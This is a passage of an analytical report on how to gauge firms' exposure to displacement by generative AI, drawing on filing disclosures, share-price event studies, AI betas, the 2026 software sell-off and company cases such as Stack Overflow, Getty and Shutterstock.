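There is some evidence that risk sections are informative. Kakhbod and colleagues found that firms with high IDE described product obsolescence in more alarming terms in the following years, even after controlling for how they had described it five years earlier. Astvansh and Simpson (2025) scored all kinds of risks that nearly 17,000 firms disclosed between 2005 and 2024, and found that they were related to the firms' operating costs.

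Companies used to describe AI in their filings mainly as good for the firm. Liu (2023), in *Measuring the Economic Impact of AI through Forward-Looking Firm Communications*, used a language model to label the passages about AI in US filings from 2016 to 2022. About 96% described a positive effect on the firm, and only 6.5% were mainly about competition.

Companies began to mention AI as a risk much more often after ChatGPT's release. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously*, searched more than 30,000 10-Ks for AI-related terms. They found that the share of companies mentioning AI in their risk factors rose from 4% for 2020 to over 43% for 2024. Among S&P 500 companies, the share rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% by August 2025, according to The Conference Board (2025), a business research group. Its *Disclosure of AI Risks Surges from 12%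 to 83%* reports that the share had reached 83% by that December.

Many of these warnings have nothing to do with losing customers. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues read the AI-risk sentences from 50 companies and found about eight on competition for every eleven on legal risks such as new regulation. Their competition category includes worries about new AI competitors, the cost of investing in AI, and adopting it too slowly. The two people labelling the sentences agreed least on this category. The Conference Board instead counts competitive threats as reputational risk, according to Fortune (2025).

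Some companies describe displacement plainly. In its 10-K for the year to September 2025, Disney warned that people could use generative AI to make low-cost content that competes with its own, according to The Pomerantz Monitor (2026), a law firm's newsletter. Chegg names ChatGPT in its 10-K as an alternative to its service. An index that counts mentions of AI would score both warnings the same as a bank's remark about the cost of complying with European AI law.

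### Boilerplate

Most companies' filings are less specific than Disney's or Chegg's. The lawyer Andrew Lee says companies draft risk factors defensively and are influenced by what similar companies write. Naming a risk that never materialises does a company little harm, but omitting one that does can lead to a lawsuit, so once a few competitors add a paragraph about AI, it is safest for the others to do the same. Stanford Law School's *Material by Design* cites a count by the Autonomy Institute, a research organisation, in which 380 of 503 S&P 500 filings added or deepened AI-risk language in 2025, but it is unlikely that the outlook for three-quarters of the largest US companies worsened in the same year.

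The best estimate of how much AI risk disclosure is boilerplate comes from *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026), which used a language model to classify 9,821 annual reports from UK-listed companies. The share that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025, and 27.4% of all 2025 reports mentioned a strategic or competitive risk from AI, more than any other kind. But only 4.3% contained what Jaworski and Sutton call substantive disclosure, meaning a specific mechanism plus concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets.

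Only about a tenth of the reports that mentioned AI risk were pure boilerplate, such as "AI is a rapidly evolving technology that may impact our business". Nearly four-fifths were more specific, naming an area of risk, but didn't explain how it would hurt the company or what managers were doing about it.

These categories are rough. When Jaworski and Sutton compared the model's choice of risk types with a human reader's, the average overlap was 0.33 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, though they think the model was often more thorough. Their test of substance also suits regulators better than investors, because a company that bluntly admitted it was losing customers to a chatbot could fail the test if it named no control, system or target.

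Listing rules also affect how often companies disclose AI risk. In 2025, 57.8% of reports from companies on the London Stock Exchange's Main Market mentioned AI risk, against 6.4% on AIM, its market for smaller companies, where governance rules are lighter. This ninefold gap surely overstates the difference in exposure between large and small companies. Jaworski and Sutton also distinguish disclosure from exposure.

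The third large study, *Unmitigated* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), estimates that 62% of the world's thousand largest companies publicly acknowledge no AI risk. Saeri and colleagues looked for 24 risks from a list that includes discrimination, fraud and loss of privacy. "Competitive dynamics" on that list refers to AI developers racing each other at the expense of safety. A company that warned only about losing customers to AI could therefore count as acknowledging no risk, so the 62% does not measure how many firms expect displacement and need not contradict the other studies.

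Some companies now draft their filings so that AI models are more likely to miss or play down what executives would rather not highlight, according to Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* (2026). This is a problem for IDE too, since it relies on a language model to read the 10-K. The chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission is also considering whether to cut back the risk-factor requirements, which would leave analysts with less to read.

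### Whether the warnings come before the losses

An AI-risk disclosure would be a useful signal if companies that made one went on to lose more sales than companies that did not. No study seems to have tested this. The closest is *Determinants and Information Content of Voluntary Artificial Intelligence Disclosure*, by Cao, Liu and colleagues, which examines US 10-Ks from 2010 to 2023.

Cao and colleagues found that companies that disclosed AI risks had higher tail risk afterwards, meaning a greater chance of an extreme loss. This gives some support for taking the warnings seriously. But an extreme loss can have many causes, including a lawsuit or a failed AI project, so the result doesn't show that customers left.

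In contrast, Cao and colleagues' other main finding was that companies that described using AI had higher sales growth the following year and hired and invested more. This held even after they allowed for the share of employees with AI skills, so the text added information beyond the workforce data. An index that counted every mention of AI as a sign of danger would have given poor scores to many of the companies that were about to grow. Deo (2026), in *AI Disclosure in 10-K Filings*, more carefully separates what firms write about AI, sentence by sentence, into measures of risk, strategy and better results.

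A warning about AI becomes less informative as more companies give one, even if the warnings are honest. Suppose that AI displaces 2% of 7,000 listed companies in a year, and that all 140 had named AI as a risk. If 43% of all companies had done so, the chance of displacement among those 3,010 would be 4.7%, a little more than double the 2% rate for all companies. In the S&P 500, where 83% name AI as a risk, the chance would rise only from 2% to 2.4%, even if every displaced company had given the warning. An analyst would learn more from the few companies that don't mention AI, or from the small group that describe a specific threat to a specific product.

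Timing is a further difficulty. Chegg's 10-K for 2025 is specific, but it describes losses that had already happened.

Testing the disclosures properly would not be hard. Someone could identify the companies whose 10-Ks for 2023 described AI as a substitute for their own products, then compare their sales since then with those of similar companies that gave only a general warning. Share prices after the filings came out could also be used to gauge how seriously investors took them.

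## Reading exposure from share prices

Share prices react to news within minutes, much sooner than patents or 10-Ks, and investors lose money when they misjudge it. Analysts use prices to estimate a company's exposure to AI in two ways. An event study measures how far the company's shares moved on a particular piece of AI news. An AI beta measures how the shares tend to move each week with growth in the use of AI models.

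Both methods measure what investors expect to happen to a company's profits. In early 2026 investors expected AI to seriously harm software companies, but by October they had largely changed their minds. Software is therefore the best test so far of how much one can learn about displacement from share prices.

### Event studies

Most shares rise and fall with the rest of the market, so a fall on the day of AI news may have nothing to do with AI. Economists therefore estimate the return they would have expected without the news and subtract it from the actual return. The difference is called the abnormal return.

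A hypothetical company sells accounting software. Over the past year, its shares have moved an average of 1.2% for every 1% move in the market. One day, an AI company releases a bookkeeping agent. The market falls 1% that day, and the software company's shares fall 9%.

expected return = 1.2 × (−1%) = −1.2%

abnormal return = −9% − (−1.2%) = −7.8%

If the company was worth $10 billion, an abnormal fall of 7.8% means investors have taken about $780 million off its value because of the news. Its abnormal return might have a standard deviation of 2% on an ordinary day, so a fall this large is very unlikely to be chance.

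The abnormal return changes if the analyst also adjusts for the company's industry, as experts often do, according to Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen (2026) in *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions*. Suppose that software shares as a group fell 6% that day, and that the company's shares usually follow them one for one, plus 0.2% for each 1% move in the market. The expected return is then −6.2% and the abnormal return only −2.8%. This industry-adjusted figure is the better one for choosing between two software companies. The figure adjusted only for the market is better for judging whether AI threatens accounting software at all, because adjusting for the industry removes most of the effect of the bad news.

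Neither figure is a probability of displacement. A 7.8% fall is consistent with a 10% chance that the company will lose 78% of its value or a 39% chance that it will lose 20%. The fall also reflects only news that investors did not expect, so the share price of a company whose troubles are already well known may hardly move when a better model comes out.

Economists often add up abnormal returns over several days, in case investors react slowly or the news leaks early. Longer windows add noise, though. With a daily standard deviation of 2%, the total over 16 trading days has a standard deviation of about 8%, so the accounting company's fall would no longer stand out. Studies with long windows therefore average over many companies or many events.

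Some news also moves the whole market, which leaves no clean baseline for the expected return. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues faced this problem in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, which studies Italy's ban on ChatGPT that began on 31 March 2023. They could not estimate how the market would have done without the ban, so they compared firms with different levels of exposure. During the ban, the more exposed Italian firms did about 8.7% worse than less exposed ones, according to a summary by the investment firm Mirova. Investors apparently thought that losing ChatGPT hurt these firms, which is consistent with Eisfeldt and colleagues' finding that exposed firms' shares rose after ChatGPT's release.

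Investors later became less confident that AI news was good news. The research firm Prometeia first measured how S&P 500 companies responded to generative-AI news in a study published in December 2025, then added 13 events from May 2025 to February 2026. It predicted each company's return from the market and from how small and cheap companies were doing relative to large and expensive ones, and it added up abnormal returns from five days before each event to ten days after. The results appear in FinTech Global's *Generative AI shifts from market boom to disruption risk*:

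| Sector | Abnormal return, events of 2022–2025 | Abnormal return, with events to February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Software and IT | +0.37% | −0.75% |
| Finance | +0.32% | −0.33% |

The change of sign is more informative than the size of the loss. A 0.75% loss is small, since a company's shares can easily move that much in a morning, and FinTech Global describes only the financial result as statistically significant. It is unclear from the article whether the later figures average only the 13 new events or include older ones. If they include older ones, the new events alone lowered software companies' shares by more than 0.75% on average.

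The average share-price reaction across a sector doesn't show which companies are in danger. It also depends on which events are included, and whoever chooses them already knows how the market reacted. Leaving out a few product launches that barely moved prices would make the average reaction look much larger.

### AI beta

Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, use a continuous record of how much people use AI, so they don't have to choose events. Their data come from OpenRouter, which passes users' requests to more than four hundred models. They measure use in tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model reads or writes. From January 2024 to April 2026, OpenRouter handled 380 trillion tokens, and its weekly total rose from 11.4 billion to 15.6 trillion.

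For each week, Borri and colleagues calculate the growth in tokens, in dollars spent and in the number of users. They put the three growth rates on a common scale, so that each has an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, and combine them into a single AI factor:

AI factor = 0.665 × token growth + 0.559 × spending growth + 0.496 × user growth

The weights come from principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of several series that captures the most variation in them. The factor captures 56.5% of the variation in the three series. In a week when token growth is one standard deviation above average, spending growth is half a standard deviation above and user growth is average, the factor is 0.665 + 0.280 + 0 = 0.945. The factor's standard deviation is 1.3, so AI use would have grown somewhat faster than normal that week.

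They then estimate each company's AI beta from its last 13 weeks of share returns:

share return = α + β(AI) × AI factor + β(market) × market return + error

The AI beta, β(AI), measures how much better or worse a company's shares did when AI use grew unusually fast, after allowing for the market. Borri and colleagues estimate it every week for about 3,400 US companies, sort the companies into five equal groups by AI beta, and record each group's average return over the following week. The averages give larger companies more weight, and returns are measured after subtracting the interest rate on safe assets.

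| Group by AI beta | Share return that goes with a one-standard-deviation rise in the AI factor | Return over the following week | Weekly volatility of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | −3.4% | −0.16% | 8.7% |
| Second | −0.9% | +0.15% | 4.9% |
| Middle | 0.0% | +0.20% | 4.2% |
| Fourth | +0.8% | +0.28% | 4.8% |
| Highest | +2.9% | +0.44% | 7.8% |

An investor who bought the highest group and bet against the lowest would have earned 0.604% a week, or about 37% a year compounded, before trading costs. Those costs would be considerable because the portfolio changes every week. Returns also rise steadily from the lowest group to the highest, unlike those Eisfeldt and colleagues found when they sorted firms by the tasks their workers do.

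To check whether AI beta just picks out technology companies in a technology boom, Borri and colleagues re-estimated the betas with other controls. The weekly gap was 0.49% with a control for technology shares and 0.53% with a control for funds that invest in AI and robotics. It fell to 0.35% with a control for semiconductor shares, and was no longer statistically significant after further adjustment for company traits that usually go with higher returns. Chip companies' strong share performance seems to explain part of the result, but probably not all of it.

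The gap was also smaller in other checks. It was 0.29% a week when every company was weighted equally. In developed markets abroad, it was 0.10% with the same equal weighting, and in emerging markets it was too small to distinguish from zero.

### What a negative AI beta means

An individual company's beta is much less reliable than the group averages because it is estimated from only thirteen weekly returns. For a company with a weekly volatility of 5%, the standard error is roughly 1.4 percentage points, while the average betas in the second and fourth groups are only 0.9 and 0.8 points from zero. Many companies are probably in those groups by chance. The two outer groups also contain the most volatile shares, which would produce extreme estimates even if they had no connection with AI. Borri and colleagues report that the return gap stayed positive when they adjusted the betas for this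 noise, so the ranking carries some information on average.

Averaging each company's beta over the whole period should remove much of the noise. Among S&P 500 companies, AppLovin, whose software helps app developers advertise and make money, had the highest average. The vaccine maker Moderna had the lowest. The cosmetics company Estée Lauder and the chip companies AMD and ON Semiconductor were also near the bottom.

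This doesn't look like a list of companies that AI is displacing. Chatbots don't replace vaccines or lipstick, and AMD sells chips to the companies building AI. Some of these companies more likely appear because investors buy AI-related shares in weeks when AI is doing well and sell whatever seems least connected with it. Borri and colleagues found that health companies and makers of non-durable goods had negative betas as a group, while the average for high-technology companies was close to zero.

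A negative beta is therefore a reason to look for a threat, but it does not establish much by itself. If a company's shares fall whenever AI use accelerates, and its customers could plausibly use AI instead of its product, the two facts support each other.

A company with an AI beta near zero may still be exposed. AI may help one of its products and threaten another, or investors may have already priced in the damage. Chegg's shares crashed eight months before the OpenRouter data begin, so a small AI beta for Chegg during the period they cover might only mean that its investors already knew about most of the threat.

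Positive betas can mislead too. Expedia, the travel-booking company, had one of the most positive betas in the S&P 500, but in February 2026 investors sold its shares, among others, because they feared AI would replace these companies. A beta averaged over two years can hide a sudden change in investors' opinion.

There are also two possible explanations for why low-beta companies earned less. AI news may have kept turning out better than investors expected, so they kept raising their forecasts for companies that gain from AI and cutting them for companies that lose. In that case, the low-beta group's poor returns would be a sign of expected displacement. Alternatively, high-beta shares may carry a risk for which investors require higher returns, and the low-beta group's poor returns would then not be evidence that it will lose customers to AI.

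Some of the evidence supports changing forecasts as an explanation. Over the five days after major model releases by the leading AI developers, high-beta companies beat low-beta ones by 1.7%. But when Borri and colleagues left out the weeks with those releases, the gap was still 0.34% a week, so news about models can't be the whole explanation.

AI beta is also nearly unrelated to the task scores. When Borri and colleagues converted their betas from companies to occupations, the correlation with each of the established measures of AI exposure, including those of Eloundou and colleagues and Eisfeldt and colleagues, was below 0.08. Averaging a task score with an AI beta would mix two different quantities, although researchers call both "exposure".

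The record covers only 108 weeks, from March 2024 to March 2026, when AI use grew extraordinarily fast. OpenRouter handles only about 2% of the world's tokens, and Borri and colleagues acknowledge that developers and other sophisticated users are probably over-represented. The share returns also end in March 2026, during the software sell-off and before the recovery.

### The software sell-off of 2026

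On 12 January 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, introduced Claude Cowork, an agent that carries out office work. On 2 February it added a legal plug-in, one of several for particular industries, that handles tasks such as reviewing contracts and drafting non-disclosure agreements. Technology shares lost $285 billion in value over the following 24 hours, according to Fortune (2026).

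Investors were worried that companies would stop paying for software subscriptions. Some saw the plug-ins as a potential replacement for widely used business products, Zahn (2026) reported for ABC News in *Why a new AI tool hammered some software stocks this week*. Others expected companies to use AI to write their own applications more cheaply. Traders called the sell-off the "SaaSpocalypse", after software as a service (SaaS), the sale of software by subscription over the internet.

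Shares in the companies closest to the legal plug-in were among the worst hit. LegalZoom, which sells legal documents online, fell 20% in one session, and Thomson Reuters, which owns a large legal database, fell nearly 16%, its biggest one-day drop on record, according to SmarterX's *The 'SaaSpocalypse' Just Wiped $300 Billion Off Software Stocks in Two Days*. A widely held fund of US software shares fell 12% in four sessions before buyers returned on Friday 6 February. By then investors had also sold shares in Expedia and London Stock Exchange Group, a supplier of financial data (Advisor Perspectives, 2026).

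The rebound did not last. Morningstar's *European Software Stocks* describes another wave of selling on 24 February, four days after Anthropic released a security tool, that hit cybersecurity shares hardest. Analysts thought the selling might be overdone, but Morningstar's chief Europe market strategist, Michael Field, said a rebound in European software could take more than twelve months.

The only academic event study of these weeks, *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026), covers eight companies that service older computer systems, sixteen financial firms that rely on such systems, and seven software and infrastructure companies for comparison. The groups' returns differed most clearly in the days around 24 February, and the difference did not depend on a single choice of window. But the groups are so small that a sharp fall in one firm's shares could account for much of the difference.

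Over the following weeks the selling spread to property, trucking and financial companies (White, 2026, *AI Disruption Continues*). On 9 April the software fund closed at its lowest level since November 2023, down more than 27% for the year. An index of software-as-a-service companies was down almost 40% (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *Software Slumps Anew With Growth Hopes ‘Dashed on the Rocks’*). The difference suggests that investors were most worried about companies that depend on subscriptions.

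In the same month, IBM reported that its software growth had slowed to 11.3%, and its shares fell 7.4%. Analysts at UBS nevertheless wrote that widespread disruption was "more likely a long-tail scenario than an immediate one", especially for suppliers of essential software whose customers rarely leave (The American Bazaar).

Salesforce, ServiceNow and Accenture then reported strong earnings, and several companies formed partnerships with AI developers, according to the Reuters report *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade* (Jose, 2026). Analysts raised their forecast for the software sector's 2026 earnings growth from 13.8% at the end of March to 20.6% by early October.

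Share prices began to recover in late June. The S&P 500 software and services index had lost more than 26% between late January and its low in April. From July to September it had its biggest quarterly rise since the second quarter of 2020, and on 6 October it reached its highest level since November 2025, up 5% on the year. *Everyone Declared Software Dead in April* (Ehsan, 2026) reports a similar recovery for the software fund, which was up 41% from April by 13 October. That would more than make up for a 27% loss.

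The S&P 500 stood at about 7,297 in the first week of December (Der Stieg, 2026, *Beneath the Index*), roughly 6.5% below its mid-October level. A software company whose shares fell by a similar amount over those weeks had an abnormal return of about zero, and its investors may be no more afraid of AI than they were before.

### Forecast or mood

Some analysts think the recovery shows that investors panicked. Rebecca Wettemann, who runs the technology research firm Valoir, told Reuters that the SaaSpocalypse "didn't happen anywhere near as fast" as some on Wall Street had expected. Adam Turnquist, a strategist at the broker LPL Financial, said AI had been "more of an enabler" for many software companies than a disruptor.

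The spread of the selling supports this view. The Economist's *Why software stocks like Salesforce, Workday, SAP and ServiceNow are getting pummelled* describes a day when Salesforce's shares fell 7% and Workday's 8%, though neither company had released any news. It also warns that investors risked misdiagnosing a slowdown in the industry's revenue. A security tool from one AI developer was weak evidence that companies would need less protection from hackers.

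Investors made their worst mistake in cybersecurity. By October CrowdStrike, Fortinet and Palo Alto Networks had each more than doubled in value over the year, because companies were spending heavily on security in response to AI. An analyst who ranked software companies by abnormal returns in late February would probably have marked the sector as one of the most threatened, just before its best run. Investors had seen that AI could do some of the work that security companies sell, but had not allowed for AI creating more of that work.

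A share price that recovers wasn't necessarily wrong when it was low. Suppose that in April investors saw a one-in-three chance that software companies would lose most of their value to AI, and thought they would otherwise be fine. Prices would fall by about a quarter. If six months of good results then cut the chance to one in twenty, prices would recover almost completely, and both prices would have been reasonable at the time. One episode can't distinguish this from panic, because a single outcome, such as software companies keeping their customers in 2026, doesn't show whether the one-in-three estimate was reasonable.

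Even a fall of 26% doesn't require a belief in an apocalypse. Take an invented software company whose profits investors expect to grow 5% a year for ever, and suppose they want a 9% annual return for holding its shares. The standard formula for valuing steadily growing profits puts the price at

next year's profit / (9% − 5%) = 25 × next year's profit

If investors lower their forecast of long-term growth from 5% to 3.6%, the price falls from 25 to about 18.5 times next year's profit, a loss of 26%. That small change in the forecast is enough to account for the whole sell-off.

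The same arithmetic limits what good earnings can show. At 5% growth, the profits of the first five years account for only about 17% of this company's price. Strong results in the summer of 2026 are direct evidence about that 17% but weaker evidence about the rest, since a company can report excellent earnings until its customers find something cheaper.

The results are evidence against the most alarming version of the fear, in which companies would quickly cancel software subscriptions and build their own tools. If many companies had been doing this, it should have started to show in sales by the autumn, and analysts probably wouldn't have raised their forecast of the sector's earnings growth by almost seven percentage points. But businesses often sign software contracts for a year or more, so a customer that decided in March 2026 to build its own system might still be paying for the old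 one.

The index is also a poor guide to the companies most at risk. It covers only members of the S&P 500, which leaves out small specialists such as LegalZoom. It also gives the largest members the most weight, so a strong year for a few giants can outweigh steep falls at smaller companies. Even among large companies, the gains in cybersecurity may be offsetting losses elsewhere.

The October price also can't show whether the April price was wrong, because investors can overreact out of relief as well as fear. Chegg's investors were right to sell in May 2023, since anyone who waited for the accounts to confirm the warning would have lost most of their money. But Chegg is only one company, and it is famous because the warning came true.

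Sales figures for the next few years will test the sell-off better than the index does. If investors were forecasting real differences between companies, the software companies with the largest abnormal share-price losses in February 2026 should have slower sales growth than those that fell less, even if the sector as a whole does well. If the sell-off only reflected investors' mood, the size of a company's loss should not predict its sales growth.

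Brian Mulberry, chief market strategist at Zacks Investment Management, told Reuters that the real test for software shares could come in the second half of 2027. By then more data centres may be running, and the extra computing power could make writing software with AI a bigger threat to companies that sell software.

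## Which firm traits go with displacement

Some companies have already lost customers to generative AI, so researchers can study what they have in common without waiting to see whether investors were right about software. Most vulnerability scores draw on these traits: how much the product overlaps with what a general-purpose model does, how hard it is for customers to leave, how easily new rivals can enter, regulation, proprietary data, and the firm's size, physical assets and investment in AI.

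Few studies observe displacement itself. Many use a proxy, such as the number of questions on a website or the number of people a firm employs, and some proxies can move in the opposite direction from the one expected. A trait may also go with success without causing it, since large and profitable firms tend to have more of everything, including AI.

### Overlap with what a general model does

Stack Overflow is a website where programmers answer one another's questions for free. Users posted 109,120 questions in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 969 in September 2026, according to KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026).

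The site was shrinking long before ChatGPT. Monthly questions peaked at 207,169 in March 2014, and many programmers blame the decline on a culture of quickly closed questions and rudeness to beginners. From that peak to November 2022, the number fell by about 7% a year. At that rate, users would still have posted about 82,000 questions in September 2026. Since ChatGPT's release the number has fallen by about 71% a year, and no other obvious cause of nearly that size arrived at the same time.

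If ChatGPT drew questions away from Stack Overflow, the easy ones should have gone first, because models answer them best. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026) sorts Stack Overflow questions by difficulty and gives each level's share of the total before generative AI and three years after its release. The table below applies those shares to KIberblick's monthly totals, so the question counts are approximate.

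| Difficulty | Share before | Share three years later | Questions, November 2022 | Questions, December 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 33% | 7% | 36,500 | 280 | −99% |
| Intermediate | 53% | 35% | 58,200 | 1,460 | −97% |
| Advanced | 13% | 58% | 14,400 | 2,430 | −83% |

The order is the one that overlap predicts, but advanced questions fell too. They would have fallen by about 72% even if the December total were 6,866, a monthly figure that Oh gives in *Stack Overflow's forum is dead thanks to AI*. That is a problem for a company that hopes to keep the hard part of its market. Stack Overflow's chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, has said that "The complex questions still get asked on Stack because there's no other place", according to Oh.

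Popular programming languages also lost more questions than obscure ones within six months of ChatGPT's release, according to research cited in *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026). Models had presumably seen far more code in the popular languages, so this is another measure of overlap.

A chatbot can answer most of the questions in Reddit's advice communities, but posting there did not fall relative to the site's hobby communities after ChatGPT's release. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, compared 26 advice communities, on subjects such as law, personal finance and technical support, with 90 hobby communities, on subjects such as knitting and houseplants. Between the winter and spring before the release and the same months a year later, posts in the advice communities rose 5.1% relative to the hobby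 communities. The results rule out a relative fall of more than 3.4%, and AI-written posts did not increase by nearly enough to hide a larger fall.

Ibrahim and Zaki then repeated the comparison at 66 earlier dates, when ChatGPT could have had no effect. At some of those dates they found apparent effects as large as those other researchers had attributed to ChatGPT, because different kinds of communities were already growing or shrinking at different rates. For example, communities for idle curiosity lost 18.3% of their posts relative to hobby communities after ChatGPT came out, but they had already been shrinking by about 18% a year.

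This is a good reason to distrust the early estimates of ChatGPT's effect on Stack Overflow, one of −25% and another of −14%. The team that reported the 14% fall had reported 2.6% in an earlier version of its study. The criticism applies much less to a fall of 99%.

The main Reddit estimate covers only the first six months after ChatGPT's release. Ibrahim and Zaki also compared 2021–22 with 2024–25, but Google's AI answers in search and its licensing deal with Reddit could also have changed posting over that period. Both comparisons measure posts, not search visits, which Reddit has lately been losing. Still, the main estimate shows that overlap alone is not enough for displacement. A plausible explanation is that people asking strangers about a lease or a diagnosis often want to hear from someone who has been through it, while a programmer with an error message just wants to fix it.

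Freelance marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr allow a closer comparison, because they sell both work that models do well and work that models do badly. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) summarises research in which demand for freelance writing and translation fell by 20–50%, while demand for machine-learning programming and chatbot development held steady or rose. This is fairly direct evidence that sellers, including translators, lose business when models can do their work, though it covers freelancers and not translation companies.

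Stevens's own data cover business spending and come from Ramp, the expense-management company where he works. Among firms that already used freelance marketplaces in early 2022, the marketplaces' share of total spending fell from 0.66% at the end of 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025. More than half of the firms that used them in the second quarter of 2022 spent nothing on them three years later. Over the same period, the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85%.

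Not all of that is displacement. Some firms would have stopped hiring freelancers anyway, and Stevens has no earlier group of customers to show how many. Dollar spending on the marketplaces kept growing until about mid-2024, so part of the fall in their share came from faster growth in other spending. Stevens also tried to isolate the effect of AI by comparing firms that relied heavily on freelancers with firms that did not. Among the heaviest users of freelancers, each dollar cut from freelance spending went with only three cents of extra spending on AI. If that ratio is even roughly right, freelancers can't win the work back with small price cuts.

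Overlap also changes as models improve. *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (2023) found little effect on image-related freelance jobs and suggested that image generators were not yet powerful enough. Research from 2025 that Stevens cites found large declines in advertisements for image work. An index that scored illustrators in early 2023 by the effects seen so far would have rated them as safe.

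### How easily customers can leave

Stock-image companies license photographs and illustrations to advertisers, publishers and website owners. Image generators can now produce many similar pictures, so the two best-known companies, Shutterstock and Getty Images, have similar overlap with AI, but their sales trends have been very different.

Shutterstock's content revenue fell 19% to $158.1 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to secwatch.observer's *Shutterstock Q3 revenue falls 33% to $173.9M* (2026). Subscribers fell from 1.06 million to 890,000 and paid downloads from 111.7 million to 90.9 million. Content revenue per download barely changed, at about $1.74 against $1.75 a year earlier. Revenue fell because customers left or bought fewer pictures, so a score based only on falling prices would have missed the decline.

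Getty's revenue fell only 2.5% in the second quarter of 2026, to $229.1 million, according to StockStory's *Getty Images (NYSE:GETY) Misses Q2 CY2026 Revenue Estimates, Stock Drops 15.2%* (2026). The chief executive said the agency business and online sales at iStock, Getty's cheaper site, were under pressure, while the larger enterprise business showed "resilience and growth". Subscriptions bring in over 40% of revenue and most subscribers renew, according to CFi.CN's *GETY二季度业绩大失预期 AI搜索颠覆与并购成本双重打击* (2026).

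Getty's enterprise and online businesses have the same owner, managers and debts, so a difference in overall strength can't explain why one did better. But comparing them doesn't isolate switching costs. Large companies may stay because they have contracts and have built Getty into their work, or because they buy things a generator can't supply, such as photographs of yesterday's match. Those are different traits, and an index that gives points for each may count one advantage twice.

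Getty's managers say that generative AI has cut the search traffic that brought new customers to iStock. Chegg had similar trouble attracting new students. Switching costs only help a firm keep the customers it already has, so how much they slow a decline depends on how quickly those customers would leave for ordinary reasons.

Looking only at bankruptcies would be misleading for these two companies. Getty filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, while Shutterstock, whose sales had fallen much further, still had $110.5 million in cash at the end of September. The difference is mainly due to debt. Getty owed $2.07 billion and had $51.6 million in cash, according to Rijo (2026), in *NYSE halts Getty Images trading after shares fall to 12 cents*, and calling off a merger with Shutterstock had cost it more than $100 million.

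AI had some part in Getty's failure. The Reuters report in Slashdot's *Getty Images Files For US Bankruptcy, Advances Restructuring Plan* (2026) attributes the collapse of the merger to both heavy debt and competition from AI imagery. The proposed plan would cut more than $500 million of the debt and cancel every share, subject to a hearing on 14 December (Rijo, 2026, *Getty Images files Chapter 11 to cut more than $500m of debt*). A company with falling sales and little debt can shrink for years, while one with Getty's debt can fail after a small loss of sales. Debt should therefore count towards a score of failure but not a score of displacement.

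### Rules that keep AI out

Regulation could protect a firm by keeping AI products out of its market. Nobody seems to have tested this against companies' sales since 2022, but one large stock-image marketplace created something close to an experiment. According to the Ryan Institute's *AI & Innovation Speaker Series* (2026), the marketplace announced in December 2022 that artists could sell AI-generated images if they labelled them, but it kept such images out of certain markets. In his talk for the series, Samuel Goldberg of Stanford compares the markets that allowed AI images with those that didn't.

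Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, found that AI images substituted for other images, increased competition and crowded out images made without AI. The quality and variety of the images on sale went up. Artists in markets closed to AI images apparently avoided some of this competition. The marketplace chose which markets to close, so those markets may have differed from the others in other ways, but comparing changes over time removes any difference that stayed constant.

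A marketplace that excludes AI images probably protects its sellers less than it appears to, because buyers can still use an image generator elsewhere. A law that requires a licensed professional to sign a document would be harder to get around.

### Data that rivals lack

Stack Overflow has done much better as a company than as a website. Its annual revenue has roughly doubled to $115 million since ChatGPT's release, and its annual loss has shrunk from $84 million to $22 million, partly because of layoffs, according to Oh. It now earns most of its money from businesses, through products such as Stack Internal, a tool that companies use to store and search their staff's knowledge. It also licenses its archive of questions and answers to AI developers.

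Most research on Stack Overflow uses website activity as its outcome. A study that does this would record a severe loss for a company whose sales had doubled.

The archive clearly has value, but it has to stay current, and few people now add to it. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (2026) divides Stack Overflow's users into those who mainly asked questions and those who mainly answered them. Among the askers, 7,308 had also written answers before ChatGPT's release. Afterwards, 2,802 of them still did so, and 611 others began. Some would have stopped anyway, but a site that depends on volunteers loses its supply of new data when it loses visitors.

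Stack Overflow disputes that it is dying. In a reply quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), it concedes that 64% of the developers it surveyed visit less often for simple questions, but says they also come to check answers that AI gave them. It presents its archive as material for training and improving AI models.

Shutterstock's results show how unreliable income from data deals can be. Its data, distribution and services segment took in $15.8 million in the third quarter of 2026, down 76%, which implies about $66 million a year earlier. The segment lost about $50 million of quarterly revenue and the picture business lost about $37 million, so more than half of the company's lost revenue came from the part that ought to benefit from owning data. The segment includes other services, and data deals may be large and irregular, so one bad quarter doesn't prove that demand has gone.

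These are only three companies, counting Chegg, whose archive failed to keep attracting students. The cases suggest that a firm can sell its data even when the data doesn't protect its original product. Eisfeldt and colleagues offer broader evidence, finding that exposed firms with more data gained more on the stock market, but those gains reflect investors' expectations rather than customers' behavior.

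### The firm's own investment in AI

Companies that invest in AI ought to be harder to displace, and they do tend to do well, but it is hard to tell which causes which. In an invented sample of 2,000 firms, large firms are three times as likely as small ones to invest in AI and a third as likely to be displaced. Investing makes no difference to any firm's risk.

| | Firms that invest in AI | Of which displaced | Firms that don't invest | Of which displaced |
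|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large firms (4% risk) | 600 | 24 | 400 | 16 |
| Small firms (12% risk) | 200 | 24 | 800 | 96 |
| All firms | 800 | 48 (6.0%) | 1,200 | 112 (9.3%) |

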